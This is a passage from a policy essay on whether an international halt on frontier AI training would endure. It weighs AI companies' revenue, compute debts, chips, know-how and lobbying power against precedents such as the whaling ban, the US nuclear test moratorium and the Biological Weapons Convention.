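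The complaint is one side's account, and several executives publicly agreeing with an essay is weak evidence that they made a deal. Amodei had publicly asked the government for "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law to allow some safety discussions, and Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs also object to what subscribers would lose, which does not show that the companies would profit. The case is still a sign of how people will interpret any AI company's support for a halt. President Donald Trump, who rejected the calls for regulation, has also questioned the industry leaders' motives.

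The plaintiffs do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby together for a rule, even one that would hurt their competitors. So companies that could not lawfully agree to stop improving their models could still ask the government to make them all stop. Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory would fit this case well, with safety campaigners supplying the moral argument. Anthropic already backs Public First, one of the committees that support safety-minded candidates. But Amodei's essay proposed a slower pace rather than a halt, and a company that supported a halt would give up the sales it expected from better models.

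Some smaller organisations hope to offer an alternative to the leading companies' products. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations whose co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, plans to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". Its members could gain from a rule that held back only the largest developers, but they would gain less from a halt that also stopped them from training a competitive model.

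### Would lasting defenders be a bad thing?

One reply to Barnett is that most of these groups are already active, and few of them would earn money from a halt. This is a fair objection to the idea that a halt would create its own supporters. But a halt could still last a long time, because a group can block repeal even if the ban neither created it nor earns it money. The anti-whaling governments have kept the whaling ban in place for forty years and gained almost no money from it.

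People who want a long halt often see durable defenders as an advantage. Some think governments should let training resume only once there is broad agreement that it is safe, or that the risk is worth taking, and they fear a halt would collapse long before then. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, warned that as countries outside the agreement caught up, politicians would come under pressure to lift the pause as soon as possible, whatever safety researchers had found. She also expected the question of when to lift it to become a culture war. If she was right about the pressure from abroad, a halt with no committed defenders would end when foreign competitors got close.

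Supporters who mainly want restrictions to last might do better with strict licensing than with a complete halt, since Astral Codex Ten points out that many industries stay heavily regulated forever and only a few libertarians complain. Barnett, who opposed a long pause, was willing to consider licences for powerful AI systems because they would let development continue.

The defenders would also have different conditions for lifting the halt. Good evidence that developers could control their models might persuade a safety researcher to support lifting it, but wouldn't address a resident's worries about electricity bills or an actor's worries about work. Adding such people to the coalition would make the halt harder to repeal, even if researchers produced the evidence it was meant to allow time for. Switzerland's ban on genetically modified crops similarly outlasted the research it was meant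 to allow time for.

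## Would AI companies keep their revenue, skills and lobbying strength during a halt?

Whalers who obeyed the 1982 decision had no whales to sell. AI companies that obeyed a training halt could go on selling the models they already had, and customers might not notice for some time that better ones had stopped arriving. How much strength the industry kept would depend on what the halt covered besides training:

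- **Training only.** Nobody may train a more capable frontier model, but existing models stay on sale and researchers may still run small experiments.
- **Training plus research.** The law also forbids work on methods that would make future models more capable.
- **Training plus deployment.** Companies must also take existing models, or the most capable of them, off the market.

Only a halt on deployment would resemble the whaling ban. The US government briefly did something like this to one company in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They were back on 1 July, less than three weeks later. Fortune (2026) reported that within days of the withdrawal, dozens of security executives had signed a letter describing the capability that worried the government as a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. One of them, Chris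 Wysopal of the security company Veracode, said that taking the models offline hurt defenders as well as attackers. A halt on training new models would draw few such protests, because it would not take away models that people already use every day.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The writer Benjamin Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. Annualised revenue, or run rate, projects a recent period's sales over a full year. Anthropic's run rate had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

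The two companies count their sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's $50 billion would be about $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). The companies' combined revenue is therefore between $130 billion and $150 billion a year.

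*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the companies' combined revenue run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Growth has slowed since then. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, and rose 47 per cent in the third, to $17.0 billion.

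An AI company that stopped training models could become more profitable for a while, provided that it could get out of its chip contracts or find another use for the chips. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of it served customers. Anthropic made an operating loss of about $0.7 billion in those six months, but would have made a profit of more than $5 billion if it had spent nothing on compute for research and training.

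### Sales kept and growth forgone

During a training halt, AI companies would lose growth before they lost existing sales. Suppose they are selling $130 billion a year when a halt begins, and sales stay at that level for three years, for a total of $390 billion. Suppose also that without the halt, sales would have doubled in the first year, which is close to their recent pace, then grown by 50 per cent in the second year and 25 per cent in the third. They would have sold $260 billion, $390 billion and $488 billion, or $1,138 billion in all, so the halt costs them $748 billion in sales.

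The result depends heavily on both assumptions. The table adds a case of weaker growth (50, 25 and 10 per cent), a case of no growth, and a halt during which sales fall by 20 per cent a year:

| Growth without a halt | Three-year sales without a halt | Forgone if sales stay flat | Forgone if sales fall 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $1,138bn | $748bn | $884bn |
| Weaker | $707bn | $317bn | $453bn |
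| None | $390bn | $0 | $136bn |

These are sales, not profits, and the companies would have had to spend a great deal to win the extra business.

Sales may still grow during the first year or two of a halt. Many businesses have only begun to use the models, and Anthropic says in its share-sale filing that customers want more computing than it can supply, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Chips no longer used for training could serve some of those customers. The Epoch AI article predicts that adoption will slow significantly after a few years. It leaves open whether each new level of capability sets off its own wave of adoption or demand for frontier AI as a whole levels off. In the first case, a halt would prevent the later waves.

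Sales could also fall. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, on the "existential" risk of businesses switching to cheaper models. Leading companies can normally respond to a cheaper rival by releasing a better model, but a halt would prevent that. How fast customers left would depend partly on whether the law let rivals catch up. PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but that the cost to a business of changing suppliers lasts longer.

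Whaling was a tiny industry compared with AI. Norway's coastal whalers earned NOK 45 million in 1983, the year after the vote, which was about $6 million then and is around $20 million in today's money. At its October run rate, Anthropic takes in that much in a little over two hours. Even if the world's whaling industry was a hundred times the size of Norway's coastal hunt, which is surely an overestimate, Anthropic would match its annual sales in nine days.

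In the strong-growth case, the companies would keep hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue during a halt and could gain an even larger sum by ending it. Few restrained industries have had both so much revenue and so much to gain from lifting the restrictions.

### Could a halt ruin them anyway?

AI companies have made commitments they can pay for only if they grow. Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute. EconoTimes reports that about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with most of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion.

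Anthropic must pay for much of its compute whether or not it uses it, but its customers have committed to spending much less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver.

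If a halt had begun in October 2026, Anthropic would have needed roughly $537 billion to cover its costs until the end of 2030. Most of that is for compute commitments, which average about $117 billion a year after the first year, well above the company's present sales of $81 billion. Other costs ran at about $16 billion a year in the first half of 2026 and have probably risen, so the estimate assumes $20 billion a year.

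| Sales during the halt | Sales to the end of 2030 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Grow 20% a year | $477bn | $60bn |
| Stay at $81bn a year | $344bn | $192bn |
| Fall 20% a year | $247bn | $289bn |
| Stop at once | $0 | $537bn |

Anthropic has a large cash reserve to draw on during a halt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand before the company sold shares to the public. The November sale raised $81.3 billion and a private placement raised another $26 billion, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Existing holders sold some of the shares and kept the proceeds, so the company has between $157 billion and $238 billion. If sales stayed flat, that might just last into 2031. The money would run out sooner if sales fell by a fifth each year, and it would cover about a year and a half to two years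 of bills if sales stopped altogether.

In practice Anthropic would cut jobs and renegotiate with its suppliers, who might accept lower payments because they would get even less if it went bankrupt. But it would struggle to rent out spare chips at a good price if a halt left every other developer with spare chips too.

Shareholders would lose money much sooner than that. The November share price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, more than eighteen times its annualised sales. If investors would pay only five times sales once the company stopped growing, it would be worth about $400 billion, and anyone who had bought at the November price would lose nearly three-quarters of their money. The company could no longer count on raising more money from investors.

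The large cloud companies have other businesses to fall back on, but by late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The count covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to thirty years, and includes some items unrelated to AI. A largely overlapping Bank of England total of just over $4 trillion also includes existing debt and SpaceX, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026).

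The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. The financing is circular because some companies have several roles. For example, cloud providers and chip companies have supplied capital or credit for part of Anthropic's build-out, and Anthropic pays them for compute. If Anthropic failed, they could lose an investment, a loan and a customer at once. Large cloud companies will have issued more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 per cent of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

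A halt, which the Bank was not considering, would cut expected earnings everywhere at once, about the worst kind of shock for such a system. A crash would weaken the industry faster than any ban weakened whaling. It would also give governments a new reason to relax the halt, because banks, pension funds and builders would be losing money too. A government might instead rescue the companies and pay them to wait, much as Japan paid to keep its Antarctic whalers at sea.

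### How quickly chips lose their value

Chips wear out, and newer ones do the same work with less electricity. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, though many of those chips probably needed only a restart or repair. Owners and some investors disagree about how long chips stay useful. In 2025 Amazon cut the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, partly because AI hardware was improving quickly. The investor Michael Burry has argued that two or three years is more realistic.

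Anthropic leases one set of chips for five years, while some of its contracts for power and facilities run for twenty. After a ten-year halt, the chips in use at the start would be nearly worthless, but the buildings and their electricity supply would still be valuable. Ships stay usable much longer than chips. Iceland's whaling company has skipped whole seasons and then hunted again with the same boats.

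If companies can keep selling their models during a training halt, they would go on replacing chips and chipmakers would go on designing new ones, so the industry could come out of the halt with better equipment than it had at the start. Restarting training would still take some work, because a large training run needs thousands of chips joined by very fast connections, while a data centre built only to answer users' questions can manage with slower ones.

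A halt on deployment would reduce demand for AI chips much more. Owners could move some to weather forecasting, drug research or other scientific computing, but these markets are far smaller, and many AI chips are poor at the high-precision arithmetic that scientific work often needs. Owners would be left with expensive equipment that loses value even when idle.

### Would the know-how survive?

Whaling skills depended on crews who kept hunting, but an AI developer already has much more of its knowledge in files it can copy. These include the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, as well as the training code and the records of past experiments, including failed ones. Other developers have published many of the basic methods, and some have released the weights of whole models, which nobody can now take back.

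Even with files to work from, the Soviet and British bomb programmes needed years of relearning, and running a very large training job also involves tacit knowledge. Engineers learn to recognise a run that is about to fail, and researchers learn which small experiments are worth repeating at full scale. But these skills are recent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates work on the first Claude to 2021–2023, so people learned to build today's models within a few years. A later team could probably learn as fast or faster, because it would know that such models can be built.

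AI systems may now hold some of this skill themselves. Anthropic describes agents that run code and pass hours of work to other agents, but says they cannot yet build and train their successors. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that in June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software. Anthropic says in its filing that its models "increasingly perform our research" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In an amended version, it adds that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI (quoted in Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

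If a stored AI model can do a large part of a researcher's work in 2026, it could do the same work in 2036 on any computer able to run it. Whaling companies could not preserve a gunner's skills this way. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that a long enough break could uninvent nuclear weapons looks much weaker for a technology that can do part of the design work itself.

People could lose their skills faster, though, if models do most of the work. An engineer who has spent three years checking Claude's code has had less practice writing code. This hardly matters while the models remain available, but if a law also switched them off, the company would have to rely on engineers who were out of practice.

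Whether AI researchers would leave the field depends on what work the halt still allows. If it stopped only training, they could make existing models cheaper to run, build products with them and study their safety. Some would leave anyway, because the most ambitious work had stopped and their shares had fallen in value. A ban on research would leave many without a lawful job in the field. They might go into finance or other software work, or move to a country that had not joined the halt.

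The best-known treaty draft would restrict research as well as training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders think GPT-4 needed in 2022. Smaller runs above a lower limit would be allowed only under monitoring. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, into facilities that inspectors could monitor. The draft would also outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

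The MIRI draft would preserve access to "current, safe AI applications", so companies could keep much of their revenue even as their research teams broke up. They would still own their chips but could not use them freely. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024), which proposes preventing superintelligence for at least twenty years, goes further and would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems. Developers would keep their stored models but could not lawfully use them to continue the research.

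Both drafts would rely mainly on law to slow a restart, because the knowledge would still exist. Research could therefore return quite quickly if there were fewer inspectors or the government changed. The whaling ban, by contrast, needed less enforcement in its later years because fewer people had the ships and skills to break it.

### Money for politics

AI companies would have no trouble paying for lobbyists. In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million, which is about twenty minutes' revenue at Anthropic's present rate of sales.

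Elections cost more, but still little compared with AI companies' revenue. Leading the Future, a committee that opposes strict AI rules and whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 midterm elections. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First in February 2026. These three sums total $210 million, less than one day of Anthropic's sales. They are early funds rather than final spending, and other donors have also paid for campaigns on both sides.

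An industry's income is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will lobby, at least until that income has almost gone. Norwegian whaling kept its government's support with fewer than 100 full-time workers. Anthropic, by contrast, lost US government support while its revenue was growing at record speed. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also declared the company a supply chain risk, and Nolan reports that an appeals court upheld that decision in September.

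AI companies also have allies that whalers never had. Landlords, power companies and chipmakers have signed contracts that depend on developers' ability to pay. The share sale has added public investors, who lose money if growth stops. Businesses that rely on a model in their daily work would resist a deployment halt at once, but would have less reason to resist a halt that let them keep using their current model.

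### Industry leaders disagree about slowing down

This money would help repeal a halt only if the companies wanted it repealed. In June 2026 Anthropic argued for keeping open an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models, as R&D World reported. Three days earlier, it had confidentially filed for its share sale. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. After Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed.

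None of these leaders has endorsed a halt lasting years. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would write rules to suit themselves. Andreessen Horowitz and the other backers of Leading the Future have paid to elect candidates who want fewer rules.

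Anthropic's plans would also conflict with a long halt. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the business plan centers on AI that builds better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get there. It would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. A binding halt would meet that condition, but it would also forbid the development that investors have just paid for.

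Those investors could not easily force Anthropic to campaign for repeal. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, can choose most of the directors. The law also requires the company to weigh the public benefit against its shareholders' interests. Its leaders could keep supporting a halt while the share price fell, though this would be harder if they had to lay off staff or ask lenders for more time.

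AI companies now disagree about how fast to go, but these divisions might not last under a halt. After five years, a company that wants a 90-day pause and a company that wants no pause would both want training to resume. In the 1970s, new regulation brought together American businesses that had previously had little in common. Some AI leaders might still prefer the halt because it protects their existing products from better rivals, or because they think the next model would be dangerous.

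### What each kind of halt would take away

| | Training only | Training plus research | Training plus deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Mostly kept for several years if customers stay, but growth is lost | The same at first, then weaker as products stop improving | Lost at once if all models go, partly kept if older ones stay |
| Equipment and skills | Mostly kept | Chips stay in use, research teams break up, stored models survive | Chips sit idle and teams break up, stored models survive unless governments order their deletion |
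| Lobbying strength | Kept, with a stronger motive to use it | Kept, though fewer researchers would speak for the industry | Depends on savings, creditors and angry customers |

Debt is the main reason to doubt the first two columns. Companies that had borrowed less, or had other businesses, would probably withstand a halt better than those that depend on selling frontier models, so the industry could become smaller and more concentrated without becoming weak.

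In the earlier invented example, an industry starts four times as strong as a ban's defenders, and they need about nine years to match it as it shrinks. They would need 28 years if the industry's strength held steady, as it might under a halt on training alone. If the halt also removed its products and its strength fell by 30 per cent a year, they would need less than three and a half years.

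## Would national-security stakes bring an AI halt to an end?

AI companies would press for training to resume, but a government that expects AI to decide wars has its own reason to keep the ability to build frontier models. It could push to end a halt even if the companies had gone bankrupt. This argument depends on predictions that governments will suspect rivals of training in secret, pay to keep skilled teams together, and exempt their own armed forces, so that the work moves into military laboratories.

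Nuclear testing is a good check on these predictions. Few technologies matter more to a defence ministry, yet the United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since September 1992.

### A moratorium with no law behind it

President George H. W. Bush signed the moratorium into law in 1992 as a temporary measure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the law forbade underground tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". India conducted a test in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Since then, each president has chosen to continue the moratorium as a matter of policy.

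The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which was meant to replace the testing halt, would ban all nuclear explosions but has never come into force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, of which eight have never ratified it and a ninth, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification. The US Senate voted it down in 1999. Campaign groups argue in the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) that all 187 signatories must still respect the treaty's purpose, but inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. An American president could end the US testing halt alone, whereas ending the whaling ban takes a three-quarters vote.

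An earlier moratorium did collapse. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958 while they negotiated, but in September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of dozens of tests. The Americans resumed underground tests within weeks but were not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. After a treaty banned atmospheric tests the following year, the US military ran a programme to stay ready to resume them. Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, turned three aircraft into flying laboratories, and Air Force crews practised for tests that never took place. Officials cut the programme's funding once they believed the treaty would hold, and it ended in 1975.

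Something similar has happened since 1992. President Bill Clinton ordered the government to stay able to resume nuclear testing within two to three years, and that remains the goal, but test readiness has had no separate budget since 2010. Security agencies may insist on readiness as a condition of a ban and then lose interest in paying for it.

### What the laboratories got instead of tests

The three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, had good reason to oppose the moratorium. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore had urged President Jimmy Carter not to accept a complete test ban. But in 1993 Congress told the Department of Energy to set up a science-based Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain the weapons without exploding them.

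A nuclear weapon starts with ordinary explosives that squeeze a plutonium core, called a pit. A full test showed whether the whole sequence worked, and stewardship studies its stages separately:

- X-ray machines photograph mock weapons as the explosives crush a harmless substitute for the pit.
- Subcritical experiments, in tunnels under the Nevada desert, squeeze real plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had carried out 34 by August 2025 and plans three a year by the end of the decade.
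- Giant lasers at Livermore briefly create temperatures and pressures like those inside an exploding weapon.
- Supercomputers combine the results in simulations, which scientists check against records of the country's 1,054 past tests.

Clinton's government promised about $4.5 billion a year for this work, roughly $10 billion in today's money. The account that pays for nuclear weapons is now more than twice that size. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) gives these figures for the agency that runs the laboratories:

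| | Approved for 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, technology and engineering | $3.3bn | $4.6bn | +38% |
| Maintaining and modernising warheads | $5.9bn | $6.5bn | +9% |
| Modernising production | $5.3bn | $8.8bn | +65% |
| All weapons activities | $20.4bn | $27.4bn | +35% |

A separate law added $3.9 billion, most of it for 2026. The moratorium explains only part of this spending. Nearly half of the proposed increase would go to production, which the country would probably be rebuilding even if it still tested weapons. But the research money is closely tied to the moratorium, because stewardship is how the laboratories vouch for weapons they cannot test by exploding them.

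The laboratories also help to justify continuing the halt in nuclear testing. Their directors assess the weapons every year and advise whether any problem requires a test. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Jack Reed said that they and the head of the NNSA had found for 25 years in a row that there was no technical need to test, according to CNDP's *US Senate warns of China’s nuclear capabilities hours before Xi-Trump summit*. Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz said in 2015 that the directors thought they understood the weapons much better than they had during the years of testing. The U.S. Senate's *HALT Act* (2025), an arms-control bill, cites his remark in support of the treaty.

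The directors are not neutral, since they run the programme that replaced testing. But the National Research Council, which has no laboratories to fund, concluded in 2012 that very small nuclear tests would add little to what stewardship already provides. The laboratories opposed a ban before it existed, gained money under it, and then gave presidents a reason to keep it. They are a better example of a defender created by a ban than anyone in whaling. But in 1999 the directors told senators they could not guarantee that stewardship would work, which helped the treaty's opponents. They could accept a moratorium that a president could end in an emergency, but were much less sure about a permanent ban.

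### Fogbank

State funding did not preserve all knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The US government stopped making it and dismantled the plant in the early 1990s, then decided in 2000 that it needed more. By then the government had lost almost all its knowledge of how to make Fogbank, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

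GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the National Nuclear Security Administration knew it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank, a warhead material, and had a sensible plan to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant, and develop a substitute in case both failed. But the new plant started about a year late, the agency did not use the pilot plant as planned, and it left the substitute until late in the project. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and the agency spent $69 million fixing Fogbank production.

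The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that any new plant for a complex material has problems, though it admitted that retirements had made these worse. A Los Alamos journal article from the same year suggests that the original recipe was incomplete. The original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed, and a modern cleaning step removed it. The first producers had not known the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written it down or taught it to anyone. The problem was therefore more than a loss of tacit knowledge, and even keeping the old staff might not have prevented it.

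The test moratorium didn't cause any of this, because it banned explosions and left manufacturing legal. The government let its ability to make Fogbank lapse because it did not expect to need the material, and paid for computers and lasers instead. Brandon Williams, who runs the NNSA, says the country "slept for almost 30 years" and that its scientific work came "at the expense of production" (Salem, 2026, *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA’s ‘business as usual’*). Williams (2026) told Congress that the agency would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization". He is asking for a bigger production budget, so he has reason to describe the neglect as severe. In *Curating the Stockpile*, Nuclear Watch New Mexico complains that officials had earlier used the trouble with Fogbank to argue for new warheads, when the solution was to put more effort into making it.

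The number of people with first-hand experience of nuclear testing is also shrinking. When the designer John Richter retired from Los Alamos, he was credited with 42 tested warheads, nearly as many as China had ever tested, according to Fialka, in *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*. A designer who was 25 when the United States last tested a weapon is now 59.

### The order to resume testing

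On 30 October 2025, on his way to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Testing is the job of the National Nuclear Security Administration (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth supported resuming tests, but within days Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions" (Losey, 2025, *Experts*).

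The government gave its main evidence in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms-control chief, said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the test-ban treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, estimated an explosion equal to ten tons of TNT, or more if China had muffled it by setting off the device in a large underground chamber, where much less of the shock reaches the rock.

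Robert Floyd, who runs the treaty's monitoring organisation, said its network had detected two very small events that day, both far too weak to identify from that data alone. China rejected the accusation. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a full-scale test was extremely unlikely, even with muffling.

"Equal" could therefore mean tests of very different sizes. According to a Hoover Institution analysis, the United States has long accused Russia of tests slightly above zero yield, which might reach the equivalent of two kilograms of TNT. Ten tons is 5,000 times as much. Tests of one to a hundred tons would help a country check its computer models and develop low-yield weapons, but probably not a new type of strategic weapon beyond its past experience.

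In March 2026 DiNanno told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like (Defense Daily, *State Department Arms Control Chief*). Some Republican Senate offices had considered asking for better readiness for very small tests. But in June the Armed Services Committee took up no amendments on testing, although it backed two new nuclear weapons for which the administration had not yet requested money (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*). In August Yeaw said that the suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing (Defense Daily, *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*).

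A simple test would take only six to ten months to prepare, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 41*, so the US government could have been ready for one by the end of August. Instead, on 30 September the NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests. The US and China had also been talking quietly about China's arsenal amid doubts over its compliance, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). They have discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, which China proposed first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Suspicion of cheating has weakened the moratorium, but so far it has led to work on detection and more talks rather than an American nuclear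 explosion.

### A ban can protect a lead

Many experts oppose new nuclear tests on national-security grounds. The United States has carried out 1,054 tests, compared with 715 by Russia and 45 by China, and has better computers for making use of the results. If every country resumed testing, China would learn far more from each new test than the United States would, so the moratorium helps to preserve the American lead. According to the Hoover Institution, no US official has argued that the country needs to test for technical reasons.

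Others in the security world disagree. In 2024 a former Trump official called for tests of new weapons to keep the United States ahead of China and Russia combined. In 2020 officials discussed using a test to gain leverage in arms talks, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026). These are political reasons to test, and a long record of good certifications does little to counter them.

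### Biological weapons

A government can more easily give up a technology it cares less about, as the United States did with biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them and limited American research to defence. Advisers had told him that germs were unreliable on the battlefield, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Some also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States would therefore protect an advantage through a worldwide ban while giving up little.

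The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It has no inspectors, and it lets countries keep germs and toxins for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme had tens of thousands of workers, according to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

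All three predictions came true in the Soviet Union. Some scientists in the programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The state paid for the work, and the military did it under cover of permitted research. The United States publicly questioned the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1980, but suspicion alone did not lead it to restart its own weapons programme, because few people in Washington thought they needed the weapon.

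American officials also disliked inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to verify the convention, saying it would endanger national security and confidential business information. It kept the ban but did not want foreigners inspecting its laboratories.

### What governments did with AI in 2026

Armed forces already depend on commercial models. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude, although Trump had told federal agencies that month to stop using the company's products. The state would therefore firmly oppose any halt that switched off existing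 models. A halt on training would leave Maven running, so the Pentagon's objection would depend more on whether it expected a rival to get a better system.

The June 2026 executive order offers evidence on both sides of this question. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but it came in the same month as the export controls on Anthropic's models, and OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials have shown that they will restrict a model on security grounds, and they could use similar powers to enforce a halt. But the framework controls who gets a model, and an agency that sees every new model first has a reason to want more of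 them. On balance, the order suggests that the government wants to manage development and would probably oppose stopping it.

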